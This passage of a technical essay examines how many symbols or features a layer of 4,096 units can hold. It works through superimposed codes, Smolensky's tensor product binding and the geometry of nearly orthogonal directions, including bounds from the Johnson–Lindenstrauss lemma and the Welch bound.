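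The figure of 48 also assumes that the memory never deletes anything. Deleting a triple turns off its units, including any it shares with triples that should remain. If all of a triple's units must be on for it to count as present, a single deletion can make another triple disappear. Touretzky and Hinton therefore suggested that 75% of the units should be enough. With that criterion, the memory holds only about 20 random triples before at least one unstored triple also tends to qualify.

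But overlap between similar items can be useful. Rumelhart and McClelland's model of English past tenses used 460 units to represent 45,325 triples of speech sounds. Each unit responded to a combination of phonetic features, so similar-sounding triples had similar patterns. According to Rosenfeld and Touretzky, this overlap is why the model could generalise to new verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland added noise to the receptive fields to increase the overlap.

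### The price of a guarantee

With random receptors, a ghost probability of 1% applies to any set of k symbols chosen without knowledge of the patterns, but some sets will still produce ghosts. Guaranteeing that no set does requires that no union of k patterns covers another pattern.

Coding theorists call a set of patterns with this property a superimposed code, and group-testing researchers call it disjunct. According to Error Correction Zoo, an online catalogue of codes, the idea goes back to a 1948 thesis by Calvin Mooers. Kautz and Singleton studied such codes in *Nonrandom binary superimposed codes* (1964), mainly for document retrieval, where the union of several patterns records a document's attributes.

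A guarantee for more symbols than units requires d to grow at least as k². *Group Testing* gives an early version of this bound, d ≥ (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which has a short proof:

1. Suppose every pattern has at most k units. Each pattern must then have a unit of its own, since otherwise one other pattern for each of its units would be enough to cover it. So there are no more symbols than units.
2. If there are more symbols than units, some pattern must therefore have at least k + 1 units. Remove that symbol and all of its units.
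3. No union of k − 1 of the remaining patterns covers another, because adding the removed pattern would give k patterns that covered it in the original code. There are still more symbols than units, so the argument repeats and removes at least k units, then k − 1, and so on down to 1.

The total is (k + 1) + k + … + 1, which is the bound. For 4,096 units it limits k to 89.

Erdős, Frankl and Füredi conjectured in 1985 that the minimum d is close to k². *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (Huang and Liu, 2026) proved this for large k. *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (Hu and Zhang, 2026) proved the stronger statement that d must be at least (k + 1)² for every k. With 4,096 units, a guarantee for 64 or more symbols at once is therefore possible only if there are at most 4,096 symbols in total, which is no more than a local code provides.

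The limit for 4,096 units is exactly k = 63. The units can be arranged in a 64 by 64 grid, with both axes labelled by the elements of the finite field of 64 elements, a number system in which division works. The grid then has 4,160 "lines" of 64 units each, and any two lines share at most one unit. If each symbol's pattern is a different line, 63 stored symbols cover at most 63 of the 64 units in any other symbol's pattern.

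Curves allow more symbols but a lower load. There are 64^(t+1) polynomials of degree t or less, and each picks one unit in every column of the grid. Two different polynomials agree in at most t columns, so the guarantee holds as long as kt is at most 63. This is a case of Kautz and Singleton's construction based on Reed–Solomon codes. The table compares the guaranteed sizes with those for random receptors.

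| Symbols present together (k) | Symbol set with a guarantee | Symbol set with a 1% ghost probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^61 |
| 21 | 16.8 million | 5 × 10^28 |
| 31 | 262,144 | 8 × 10^18 |
| 50 | 4,160 | 10^11 |
| 63 | 4,160 | 220 million |
| 100 | 4,096 (local code) | 33,000 |

Better constructions might increase some of the guaranteed sizes, but the last one is the maximum. According to *Disjoint pairs in set systems and combinatorics of low rank matrices* (2024), the best known upper bound, due to D'yachkov and Rykov, limits m to k raised to a power of order d/k². The best known constructions reach only 2 raised to a power of that order. Ugo Vaccaro explained in a talk summarised in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) that the number of units, d, must be at least of order k² log m / log k, and that order k² log m is enough.

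The extra factor of k arises because the guarantee has to cover every set of k symbols. For a single set, random patterns need about ek ln m units to avoid about m possible ghosts. There are roughly m^k/k! possible sets, and the logarithm of that number is about k ln m, so the same method needs about ek² ln m units to avoid ghosts in all of them.

Rosenfeld and Touretzky concluded that capacity is proportional to the number of units, whatever the other parameters, and that this should hold for all reasonably efficient schemes. They are right for random patterns if the symbol set and the ghost probability stay fixed. Inan, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) likewise report in *On the Optimality of the Kautz-Singleton Construction in Probabilistic Group Testing* that order k log m tests are enough when a small probability of error is acceptable.

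The conclusion does not extend to a strict guarantee with one fixed pattern per symbol. In that case, if there are more symbols than units, doubling the units multiplies the guaranteed load by only about 1.4. The formula for bounded overlap does not reflect this because it gives an upper limit that actual codes often cannot approach. For 900 units and k = 30, the formula allows about 60,000 symbols, but Hu and Zhang's theorem limits any such code to 900.

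Partitioned binary coding provides a strict guarantee and still has a capacity proportional to the number of units, because it doesn't give each symbol a single fixed pattern. With 4,096 units and k = 100, each slot has 40 units, enough for 2^20 (about a million) symbols. Using every pattern with exactly 20 of the 40 units on would increase this to about 1.4 × 10^11, since no such pattern can cover another. However, storing a symbol requires finding an empty slot, and checking for one requires looking in all 100 slots.

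## Tensor product binding and its multiplied dimensions

Touretzky and Hinton picked at random which letters each unit of their working memory responded to. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky gave a general rule for building a structure's pattern from the patterns of its parts. He began the work as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had argued that the way neural networks represent things makes them inadequate models of thought.

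The rule treats a structure as a set of roles and the items that fill them. In "Mary sees John", Mary fills the role of agent and John fills the role of patient. Each filler has a pattern over a units, the vector f, and each role has a pattern over b units, the vector r. Their tensor product f ⊗ r contains every product of an entry of f and an entry of r, so it takes a layer of d = ab units. The vector for the whole structure is the sum over its bindings:

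s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ.

In Smolensky's network, each binding unit multiplies the activity of one filler unit by that of one role unit and adds the result to its own activity. The network can form bindings one after another with the same filler and role units, or several at a time if it has extra sets of them. The load k is the number of bindings that the binding units can hold, which is independent of the number that the network can form at a time. Because the units add numbers instead of just switching on, subtracting a binding's vector removes only that binding, which was not possible in the memory for triples.

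### A sentence in four units

Let Mary be (10, 5) and John (5, 10), and let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role (0.6, 0.8). Both role vectors have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. The table shows the activity of the four binding units.

| Binding unit | Mary ⊗ agent | John ⊗ patient | "Mary sees John" | "John sees Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler unit 1, role unit 1 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 11 |
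| Filler unit 1, role unit 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Filler unit 2, role unit 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| Filler unit 2, role unit 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The two sentences have the same names and roles but different vectors, so the code shows who sees whom.

The vector (1, −0.75) recovers the agent of "Mary sees John" because its inner product with the agent role is 1 and with the patient role is 0. Applying it to the first two units gives 13 − 0.75 × 4 = 10, and applying it to the last two gives 11 − 0.75 × 8 = 5. Together these form (10, 5), which is the vector for Mary. The vector (0, 1.25) recovers the patient in the same way, giving (5, 10), which is the vector for John.

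### Exact unbinding

Smolensky's Theorem 3.1 states when this works. Each role must have at most one filler, and the vectors of the filled roles must be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A linear operation then recovers every filler exactly. The proof has three steps:

1. Since r₁ is not a weighted sum of the other role vectors, some part of it is perpendicular to all of them. Scale that part so that its inner product with r₁ is 1. This is the unbinding vector u₁, and its inner product with every other role vector is 0.
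2. Arrange s as a grid with a row for each filler unit and a column for each role unit, and take the inner product of each row with u₁. The result is the sum of all the fillers, each multiplied by the inner product of its role vector with u₁.
3. That inner product is 1 for the first role and 0 for the rest, so only f₁ remains. The same steps work for every other role.

With 4,096 units and a = b = 64, the code can therefore fill 64 roles at once, each with any vector of 64 numbers. Unlike the memories for arbitrary symbols, it does not need most roles to be empty, and one weighted sum recovers each number in a filler.

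The number of features depends on the fillers. *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (Smolensky, 2012), a summary of the later theory, requires linearly independent vectors for the fillers as well as the roles. This allows up to 64 fillers and 4,096 bindings, the same capacity as a local code. The vectors for the bindings are also linearly independent, so one fixed weighted sum per binding recovers any combination of them exactly.

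Theorem 3.1 puts no condition on the fillers, so there can be far more than 64 of them. Suppose each role has its own 64 on/off units and every pattern over them is a filler. Each role then has 2^64 possible fillers, which makes about 1.2 × 10^21 possible bindings across the 64 roles. Even when every role is full, only 64 bindings are present, so the features are extremely sparse. The number of possible bindings equals the limit k · 2^(d/k) from the counting bound, and the code can reach it because it never has to represent two fillers in one role. A weighted sum with a threshold can test for any one binding, but the most similar wrong filler differs in only one unit, so the test tolerates little noise.

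The condition that each role has one filler matters when a layer holds two structures. Suppose it holds the sum of the vectors for "Mary sees John" and "Ann sees Bob". Unbinding the agent gives Mary plus Ann, and unbinding the patient gives John plus Bob. The sum for "Mary sees Bob" and "Ann sees John" is the same vector, so the binding problem recurs at the level of whole sentences, because the vector doesn't show which agent goes with which patient.

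Smolensky describes this ambiguity for pairs of letters. One remedy is to define roles by context instead of position. In the pair AB, the letter A then fills the role "left neighbour of B", and the sum for AB and CD differs from the sum for AD and CB. But this requires a role for each of the 26 letters instead of one for each of two positions, so linearly independent roles need 26 dimensions instead of two.

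### Slots as a special case

If a role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, f ⊗ r is a copy of f in a pool of a units that belongs to that role. This is a slot code, which Smolensky calls semi-local. If the fillers are local too, every binding has its own unit. His example is NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input had seven pools, one for each letter position, with a unit for every letter in each pool. The conjunctive grid of 64 by 64 zones also has one unit per binding, with the horizontal zone as the filler and the vertical zone as the role.

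Coarse coding can supply distributed vectors for the same scheme. Smolensky illustrates this with the energy of a speech sound at a given moment. A peak over four units represents the energy and a peak over five units represents the time, so their product is a two-dimensional peak over 20 units.

Touretzky and Hinton's memory for triples also fits the tensor product scheme, although it uses only a small part of the product. If each position in the triple had its own pool of 2,000 units, the full product would have 2,000³, or eight billion, binding units. The memory consists of the 2,000 on the diagonal, where the first unit combines the first units of all three pools, the second combines the second units, and so on.

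Distributed roles hold no more than slots do when unbinding is exact. With 64 perpendicular role vectors of length 1, the code is a rotation of 64 slots. Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky acknowledge in *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing* that their distributed roles save no units for this reason.

With distributed roles, neighbouring positions can have similar vectors, so what a network learns about an item in one position partly carries over to the next. But similar roles are harder to unbind when there is noise. The unbinding vector gets longer as the roles get closer, and it multiplies any random error in the binding units by its length. That length is 1.25 in the example with Mary and John, but it would be about 7 for two roles with a cosine of 0.99.

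### More roles than role dimensions

Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, contrasts slots with the gradual overloading typical of neural networks. A slot code works perfectly until all its pools are in use, and then it can store nothing more. Distributed roles have no fixed limit, because a 64-dimensional space contains infinitely many vectors to use as roles, though at most 64 of them can be linearly independent.

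Exact unbinding can still work with more than 64 possible roles, since the theorem requires linearly independent vectors only for the roles that a structure fills. If 1,000 roles have random vectors in 64 dimensions, any 64 of them are almost certainly linearly independent. But each role's unbinding vector then depends on which other roles are filled, so these must be known before unbinding.

Smolensky's alternative, self-addressing unbinding, uses the role vector itself in place of the unbinding vector. It needs no information about the other roles, but it lets their fillers in. For role vectors of length 1, the result for role i is

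fᵢ + the sum of cos θᵢⱼ · fⱼ over all other filled roles j,

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the two role vectors. Smolensky calls the cosine the intrusion of role j into role i. In the example, using (1, 0) to unbind the agent gives (13, 11), which is Mary plus 0.6 times John.

His Theorem 3.5 gives the size of the intrusions when the role vectors are random and have length 1. The squares of such a vector's b entries add up to 1, so each entry is typically about 1/√b. The cosine with any fixed direction is of the same size, because the axes could be rotated to make that direction one of them. Integrating over the sphere, Smolensky finds an average absolute intrusion of about

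√(2 / (π(b − 1))).

For 64 role dimensions this is 0.10. A structure with n bindings has n − 1 intrusions into each role, and their absolute values add up to 1 when

n = 1 + √(π(b − 1)/2),

which is 10.95 for b = 64. By this measure the code saturates at about 11 bindings, and the number grows only as the square root of the role dimensions.

Smolensky calls the estimate very conservative because it adds up the sizes of the intrusions as if they all pointed in the same direction. The cosines are as often negative as positive, so many of the errors cancel. For independent random roles, the average squared length of the total error is (n − 1)/b times the squared length of a filler, if all fillers are equally long. The typical error therefore equals the length of a filler when n = b + 1, or 65 bindings when b = 64. The table compares the two measures for 64 role dimensions.

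| Bindings (n) | Sum of absolute intrusions | Typical error, as a fraction of a filler's length |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 17 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| 33 | 3.2 | 0.71 |
| 65 | 6.4 | 1.00 |
| 257 | 26 | 2.00 |

The two measures also grow at different rates. Increasing the role dimensions from 64 to 256 raises Smolensky's estimate from 11 bindings to 21, but it raises the number of bindings at which the typical error is as large as the filler from 65 to 257.

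The right filler can often be identified even when the error is as long as the filler itself. If the fillers come from a list of 1,000 random vectors with 64 entries each, the error points in a roughly random direction, and the right filler is the closest vector on the list more than 99% of the time. Finding it requires an extra step after the linear readout, which is to compare the result with every vector on the list.

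Smolensky calls this behaviour graceful saturation and defines it by two conditions. Beyond some number of bindings, some structures share a vector, but changing any one filler still changes the vector, however many bindings there are. A slot code fails the second condition because an item without a slot has no effect on the vector.

A calculation in one of his footnotes shows how the overload begins when a 65th role vector, equally close to all the others, is added to 64 perpendicular ones. Its cosine with each is 1/8. If all 65 roles are full, self-addressing unbinding returns each of the first 64 fillers with an eighth of the 65th added. The 65th filler comes back with an eighth of every other filler added, and for random fillers those 64 errors add up to a vector about as long as the filler itself. The 65th filler is therefore the most distorted, but it is not lost.

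A tensor product's use of its dimensions is also limited by the overlap between bindings that share a filler. Smolensky notes that the inner product of two bindings is the inner product of their fillers times that of their roles. Two bindings with the same filler are therefore as similar as their roles, so for random roles in 64 dimensions the average absolute cosine between them is about 0.10. For two random directions in the full 4,096 dimensions, the average is only about 0.012. Bindings that share neither a filler nor a role come close to that, at 0.01.

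### Nesting

Fillers and roles can themselves be structures, and each level of structure adds another vector to the product. For example, Rumelhart and McClelland's model of past tenses represents the vowel in "weed" together with the sounds on either side of it. In Smolensky's terms, the vowel fills the role "between w and d". That role is a binding of w and d, so the result is a product of three vectors. Rumelhart and McClelland discarded many of the products to save units.

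The table shows how quickly a layer of 4,096 units runs out of dimensions, and how many units the layer would need to keep 64 entries for every vector.

| Vectors in the product | Entries in each, with 4,096 units | Units needed for 64 entries in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 16 | 262,144 |
| 4 | 8 | 16.8 million |
| 6 | 4 | 69 billion |

With six vectors of four entries each, exact unbinding can distinguish only four roles at each level. A conjunctive code for edge segments has the same problem.

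Legendre and colleagues reduced the growth for binary trees, in which every branching point has a left and a right branch. They use only two role vectors, r₀ for "left" and r₁ for "right", and reuse them at every level. A tree with left part p and right part q has the vector p ⊗ r₀ + q ⊗ r₁, where p and q can be trees too. The tree [A [B C]] becomes

A ⊗ r₀ + B ⊗ r₀ ⊗ r₁ + C ⊗ r₁ ⊗ r₁.

Products of different lengths can't be added, so each depth has its own group of units. Two independent role vectors need two dimensions, so each level has twice as many units as the one above it. If depth 0 has a units, depth h has a · 2^h, and a tree of depth up to D needs a(2^(D+1) − 1) units in total.

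Their test network represented each of seven words or markers with three units and handled trees up to depth 4, which takes 93 units by this formula. It turned the parse tree of an active or passive sentence into a logical form, such as "feared(Minsky, all connectionists)" for "All connectionists are feared by Minsky". Taking trees apart and joining them are linear operations in this code, so a single matrix could do all the rearranging for each sentence type. A small extra circuit checked whether the sentence was passive and selected the matrix.

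For 4,096 units, the formula gives these limits.

| Entries in each filler | Greatest depth | Items in a full tree of that depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 | 32 |
| 16 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 9 | 512 |

### The cost of depth

The main objection to the scheme is that the number of units it needs grows too fast for deep structures. Smolensky himself wrote in 1990 of "potentially prohibitive growth" in the number of binding units and left ways of controlling it to later work. In *Holographic Reduced Representations*, Plate cited this growth as a reason to look for a different binding operation. According to *Biological cognition*, a draft book chapter on how neurons could represent syntax, scaling was the main problem that kept modellers from adopting tensor products. The chapter adds the practical difficulty that a network has to handle vectors of different sizes, which may not be known in advance.

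The number of units that tensor product binding needs grows with a tree's depth rather than with the number of items in it, so the excess is largest for trees that are deep but thin. A full tree of depth 5 has 32 items, and giving each a slot of 64 units would take 2,048 units, about half of what the tensor product needs. By contrast, a sentence of 20 words has a tree of depth 19 if each word branches off to the left and the rest of the sentence continues to the right. With 64 entries per word, a code that covers all trees of that depth needs about 67 million units, whereas a plain list of 20 positions needs 1,280. Nearly all the extra units belong to positions that this sentence leaves empty.

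Al-Mehairi and Coecke (2015) raise a related complaint in *Compositional Distributional Cognition*, arguing that the scheme can't compare "Comedians tell jokes" with "Comedians tell funny jokes" as whole sentences because their structures differ. In the code for binary trees, "jokes" is at depth 2 in the first sentence and depth 3 in the second, so the same word in the same grammatical relation activates a separate group of units in each.

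Sharing roles across levels answers only part of the objection. It makes the code simpler to specify, because two vectors define the roles for every position in the tree. Smolensky also shows that the matrix for any operation built from the basic tree operations consists of copies of one finite matrix, so the same small set of weights works for structures of every size. But the layer still needs *a* units for each possible position, the same number as a slot code for the same tree. Legendre and colleagues concede that representing deep structure exactly takes considerable resources.

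Limiting the depth is a reasonable solution if the structures are shallow and bushy, as the limits for 4,096 units show. A designer can also choose flatter roles, such as positions in a list, but the vector then no longer shows which words form a phrase.

Legendre and colleagues suggest a third option: let the role vectors be linearly dependent and accept some error in return for greater depth. Theorem 3.5 gives a sense of this tradeoff. If each of the million or so positions in a tree of depth 19 gets a random role vector with 64 entries, the 20-word sentence fits into 4,096 units instead of 67 million. Self-addressing unbinding then returns each word's vector with a typical error of about 0.54 of the vector's length. However, whoever decodes the sentence must either know the shape of the tree or distinguish 20 full positions from a million empty ones. Random roles also rule out the linear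 operations for taking trees apart, since no matrix can map a million unrelated vectors in 64 dimensions to the vectors of their branches.

For Microsoft's *RM Roles* project, Coleman Haley, Smolensky and Jianfeng Gao asked whether tensor products can encode trees without adding a factor for every level. Plate compressed each binding to the size of its parts instead of keeping the full product. This stops the number of dimensions from growing but makes unbinding approximate, even for a single pair.

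## How many nearly orthogonal directions a space holds

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Smolensky exceeded this limit by using random role vectors with small, nonzero cosines between them, and superposition does the same with feature directions.

The coherence μ of a set of m unit vectors is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. The number of nearly orthogonal directions a space holds is the largest m for which μ can stay at or below a tolerance ε. This is a geometric limit, separate from how many features can be active together.

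### Two random directions

Suppose a coin toss sets each of a vector's d entries to 1/√d or −1/√d, which gives the vector length 1. The cosine between two such vectors is the average of d random signs, +1 for each entry where the vectors agree and −1 for each where they differ. Each sign has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors with entries of +1 or −1 has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. For a cosine of 0.1, the two vectors would have to agree in 55% of their entries. The expected number of agreements is 2,048 with a standard deviation of 32, so 55% is more than six standard deviations above the mean.

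Vectors with uniformly random directions behave nearly the same way. According to *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013), most angles between random points on a high-dimensional sphere are close to 90°. For d = 4,096, about 95% of them lie between 88.2° and 91.8°. In three dimensions, the cosine of the angle is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1.

### From one pair to a whole set

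A single pair that is too close spoils a packing, so the count depends on how rare large cosines are. Garg and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

Pr(|cosine| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2).

The proof is short:

1. For a random sign X and any s > 0, the average of e^(sX) is (e^s + e^(−s))/2, which is at most e^(s²/2). The d signs are independent, so for their sum S the average of e^(sS) is at most e^(ds²/2).
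2. If S exceeds dε, then e^(sS) exceeds e^(sdε). A positive quantity exceeds a given value with probability at most its average divided by that value, so here the probability is at most e^(ds²/2 − sdε).
3. Setting s = ε makes this as small as possible, exp(−dε²/2). Large negative cosines are just as likely as large positive ones, which accounts for the factor of 2.

Now draw m vectors at random. They form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the probability that at least one pair is too close is at most the sum of the probabilities for all the pairs. That sum is less than m² exp(−dε²/2), which is at most 1 as long as

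m ≤ exp(dε²/4).

Some outcome of the coin tosses must then produce a set with no bad pair. For d = 4,096, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions at ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10^17 at ε = 0.2, because doubling the tolerance quadruples the exponent.

Choosing the directions one at a time fits more of them. A new random vector is too close to at least one of the m vectors already chosen with probability at most 2m exp(−dε²/2), so another can be added as long as m is below ½ exp(dε²/2). This roughly squares the number of directions, giving about 390 million at ε = 0.1. In *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, Alon obtains similar exponential growth from a variant of the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, a standard result in coding theory.

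### When the exponential is small

For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, exp(dε²/4) guarantees only about 12 nearly orthogonal vectors. Choosing vectors one at a time raises the guarantee to about 75. Both guarantees are useless here because the 1,000 coordinate axes are already perpendicular.

The quantity dε² is the square of the tolerance measured in standard deviations of a random cosine. A tolerance of 0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations in 4,096 dimensions but only 3.2 in 1,000. exp(dε²/4) exceeds d, the number of exactly orthogonal directions, only when dε² is larger than 4 ln d, so exponential growth guarantees little until dε² is large. This requires about 3,200 dimensions at ε = 0.1, or a tolerance above 0.09 in 4,096 dimensions.

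The figure of 12 is low because the method is weak, though, not because the space lacks room. *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation* (Nelson, Nguyễn and Woodruff, 2012) describes how to build directions from the Reed–Solomon patterns that Kautz and Singleton used for group testing. Each pattern becomes a vector of length 1, with equal entries in the pattern's places and zeros elsewhere, so the cosine between two vectors is the fraction of places that their patterns share. On a 31 by 31 grid, polynomials of degree 3 or less give 31^4 patterns, and any two share at most three of their 31 places. A space of 961 dimensions therefore holds 923,521 directions with cosines of at most 3/31, or about 0.097.

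The 64 by 64 grid that guaranteed ten stored symbols without a ghost also gives 4.4 × 10^12 directions in 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between any two of them is at most 6/64, or 0.094.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

The usual citation for exponentially many directions is a lemma that Johnson and Lindenstrauss published in 1984, although it is about distances. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, state it as follows. Let X be any set of N points in a Euclidean space, and let ε lie between 0 and ½. Then there is a map f from X into d dimensions, with d = O(ε^−2 log N), such that for all x and y in X

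(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖².

The O means "at most a constant times". The number of dimensions in which the points start does not matter.

A packing follows if the points are well chosen. Nelson and colleagues take the origin and m perpendicular unit vectors in m dimensions:

1. Shift the images so that the origin maps to the origin. The squared length of every other image is then between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
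2. The original vectors are √2 apart, so the squared distance between two images is between 2 − 2ε and 2 + 2ε.
3. Twice the inner product of two vectors equals the sum of their squared lengths minus the squared distance between them. The inner product of two images is therefore between −2ε and 2ε.
4. Dividing by the lengths gives a cosine of at most 2ε/(1 − ε) in absolute value.

The packing therefore has m directions in O(ε^−2 log m) dimensions. Getting cosines of 0.1 this way requires the lemma's ε to be about 0.048, so the direct count gives a better guarantee. The two arguments are closely related, because the standard proof of the lemma applies a random linear map, which turns perpendicular vectors into random ones, and then adds up the failure probabilities of all the pairs.

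*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that neural networks represent more features than they have neurons. To show that this is plausible, it notes that an n-dimensional space can hold exp(n) "almost orthogonal" vectors, citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It is common, but wrong for several reasons, to read exp(n) as the number of features a layer can use. The N in the lemma counts points whose distances are approximately preserved by a map, and it counts directions only if the points are specially chosen. The expression exp(n) also leaves out the tolerance ε, which sets how far from orthogonal the vectors may be. For 4,096 dimensions, exp(n) has 1,779 digits, while at ε = 0.1 the guarantee for a random set is 28,000 vectors.

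More importantly, the derivation compares directions only in pairs. In a real layer, several features are active at once and their interference adds up, so keeping the total small requires a much smaller tolerance for each pair. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that interference does harm and say that sparse features limit it.

### Is the lemma's dimension the best possible?

Larsen and Nelson proved that, for nearly the whole useful range of ε, some sets of N points need a dimension of order ε^−2 log(ε²N), whatever map is used. Their hard sets contain perpendicular unit vectors and sums of s = 1/(256ε²) of those vectors, scaled to length 1. The inner product of a scaled sum with one of the perpendicular vectors is 1/√s = 16ε if the sum includes that vector and 0 otherwise. A map that preserves distances as the lemma requires can change these inner products by at most 4ε, so one can still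 tell from the images which vectors went into each sum. With too few dimensions, the images could be encoded in fewer bits than it takes to record all those choices, which is impossible.

This theorem limits maps that have to work for every set of points. It does not limit packings, which need only the perpendicular vectors. Earlier lower bounds had used nearly perpendicular sets as their hard case, and Larsen and Nelson had to abandon these because such sets can do better than the lemma when ε is very small. In Larsen and Nelson (2014), in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*, the dimension that suffices for m nearly perpendicular vectors is of order

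ε^−2 · min{log m, (log m / log(1/ε))²}.

Random vectors achieve the first expression and Reed–Solomon codes the second.

The lemma can be improved for very small tolerances. Alon and Klartag (2016), in *Optimal compression of approximate inner products and dimension reduction*, extended the lower bound to smaller ε by counting the bits needed to store all the inner products approximately. They showed that the dimension must be at least of order ε^−2 log(2 + ε²N). Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that a linear map achieves this bound up to a constant factor.

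Jain's proof repeatedly halves the number of dimensions. A single random map from 2r dimensions to r changes some squared lengths too much if there are many of them, so Jain changes the map in small random steps. Once a squared length has changed as much as allowed, later steps keep it fixed. A symmetric matrix on r dimensions has about r²/2 free entries, so the process can hold on the order of r² lengths fixed and still change the map. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found this construction after Jain gave it a reformulation of the problem and references to related work.

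For packings, the new bound helps exactly where exp(dε²/4) is too small to be useful. Solving it for the number of directions gives roughly exp(c·dε²)/ε², for some constant c. When dε² is a large enough constant, 1/ε² is proportional to d, so the guaranteed number of directions is at least proportional to d, rather than only a dozen.

### Limits from above

The simplest upper limit on a packing is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974. Alon gives a proof that uses the m by m matrix of all inner products between the m vectors, which has ones on its diagonal. Because the vectors lie in d dimensions, the matrix has rank at most d, so at most d of its eigenvalues are nonzero.

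1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is m. Since at most d of them share this total, their squares add up to at least m²/d.
2. The squares of the eigenvalues also add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries. That is at most m + m(m − 1)μ².
3. Comparing the two gives

μ² ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

For 4,097 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 1/4,096. The vectors from the centre of a regular simplex (the higher-dimensional equivalent of a tetrahedron) to its corners achieve it. With 8,192 directions, the coherence is at least 0.011. As the number of directions m grows, the bound rises towards 1/√d, or 1/64.

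For tolerances below 1/√d, *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) rearranges the inequality into a limit on the number of directions:

m ≤ d(1 − ε²) / (1 − dε²).

At a tolerance of ε = 0.01, a space of 4,096 dimensions holds at most 6,936 directions. Exponential packing is impossible when the tolerance is well below the typical size of the cosine between two random directions.

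For larger tolerances, Alon raises every entry of the matrix to the power j. The ones on the diagonal stay as they are, and the other entries shrink to at most ε^j. The rank grows, but only to C(d + j − 1, j) at most. With a suitable j, the earlier argument applies to the new matrix and shows that

d ≥ c · log m / (ε² log(1/ε))

for some constant c, provided that ε is between 1/√m and ½. Hence m is at most exp(C·dε² log(1/ε)) for another constant C. Larsen and Nelson note that the same limit follows from Welch's own inequalities for higher powers.

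The exponent for random directions is proportional to dε², which is smaller than Alon's limit by a factor of log(1/ε), up to a constant. For a fixed tolerance ε, random directions are therefore optimal up to the constant in the exponent. For very small tolerances, the logarithm in Alon's bound can't be removed, because it also appears in the exponent for packings built from Reed–Solomon codes, as Larsen and Nelson explained in 2014.

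### How close random directions come to the best

At d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the lowest power at which Welch's inequalities give any limit on m is 110, and it limits m only to about 10^220. Linear programming gives much tighter limits. According to *Game of Sloanes* (2019), which compares several such bounds with the best known packings in complex spaces, Delsarte and coauthors developed this approach and Kabatyansky and Levenshtein generalised it. The last column of the table uses their method.

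| Tolerance (ε), for d = 4,096 | Random, drawn at once | Random, one at a time | Reed–Solomon patterns | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 84 | 16.8 million | 10^19 |
| 0.1 | 28,000 | 390 million | 4.4 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^44 |
| 0.2 | 6 × 10^17 | 1.9 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^118 |

The columns for random directions give guaranteed counts, which are somewhat pessimistic. Using the exact probability of a large cosine instead of Hoeffding's bound raises the 390 million to about 7 billion, which is still far fewer than the Reed–Solomon patterns provide at the same tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.2, random directions far outnumber the Reed–Solomon patterns. The upper limits are so much higher than all of these counts that the true maximum remains uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

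The comparison is more precise if the number of directions is fixed and the coherence varies. Some of the best packings consist of mutually unbiased bases. In d dimensions, each basis is a set of d perpendicular directions, and any two vectors from different bases have an absolute cosine of 1/√d. An example in *Game of Sloanes* has six bases of five vectors each in five complex dimensions, and no set of 30 vectors in that space has lower coherence.

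In 4,096 real dimensions, a family of binary codes called Kerdock codes yields 2,049 such bases, which together contain about 8.4 million directions with a coherence of 1/64. This is the lowest coherence possible for a set this large, because any set of more than d(d + 1)/2 directions has a coherence of at least 1/√d. In a random set of the same size, the closest pair typically has a cosine of about 0.12 in absolute value, nearly eight times as large.

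Even a random set of 28,000 directions has a coherence of about 0.094. The Welch bound for 28,000 directions is 0.0144, and any 28,000 of the Kerdock directions have a coherence within about 8% of that bound.

But random directions look this poor only because of their closest pairs. Step 2 of the Welch proof replaces every squared cosine with the largest one. Without that step, the proof shows that the average squared cosine in any set is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). For random directions, the expected average is 1/d, and with 8.4 million directions the lower bound is only about 0.05% below this. A typical pair of random directions is therefore about as close to perpendicular as a typical pair in the optimal packing.

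## How many features can be active at once

A packing compares feature directions two at a time, but the activity of a layer is a sum of several directions. Suppose feature i has a value zᵢ between −1 and 1 and a direction aᵢ of length 1. The activity is then z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, where at most k of the values are not zero. The simplest readout takes the inner product of this sum with the feature's own direction, which gives

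zᵢ + the sum of zⱼ · cos θᵢⱼ over all other active features j.

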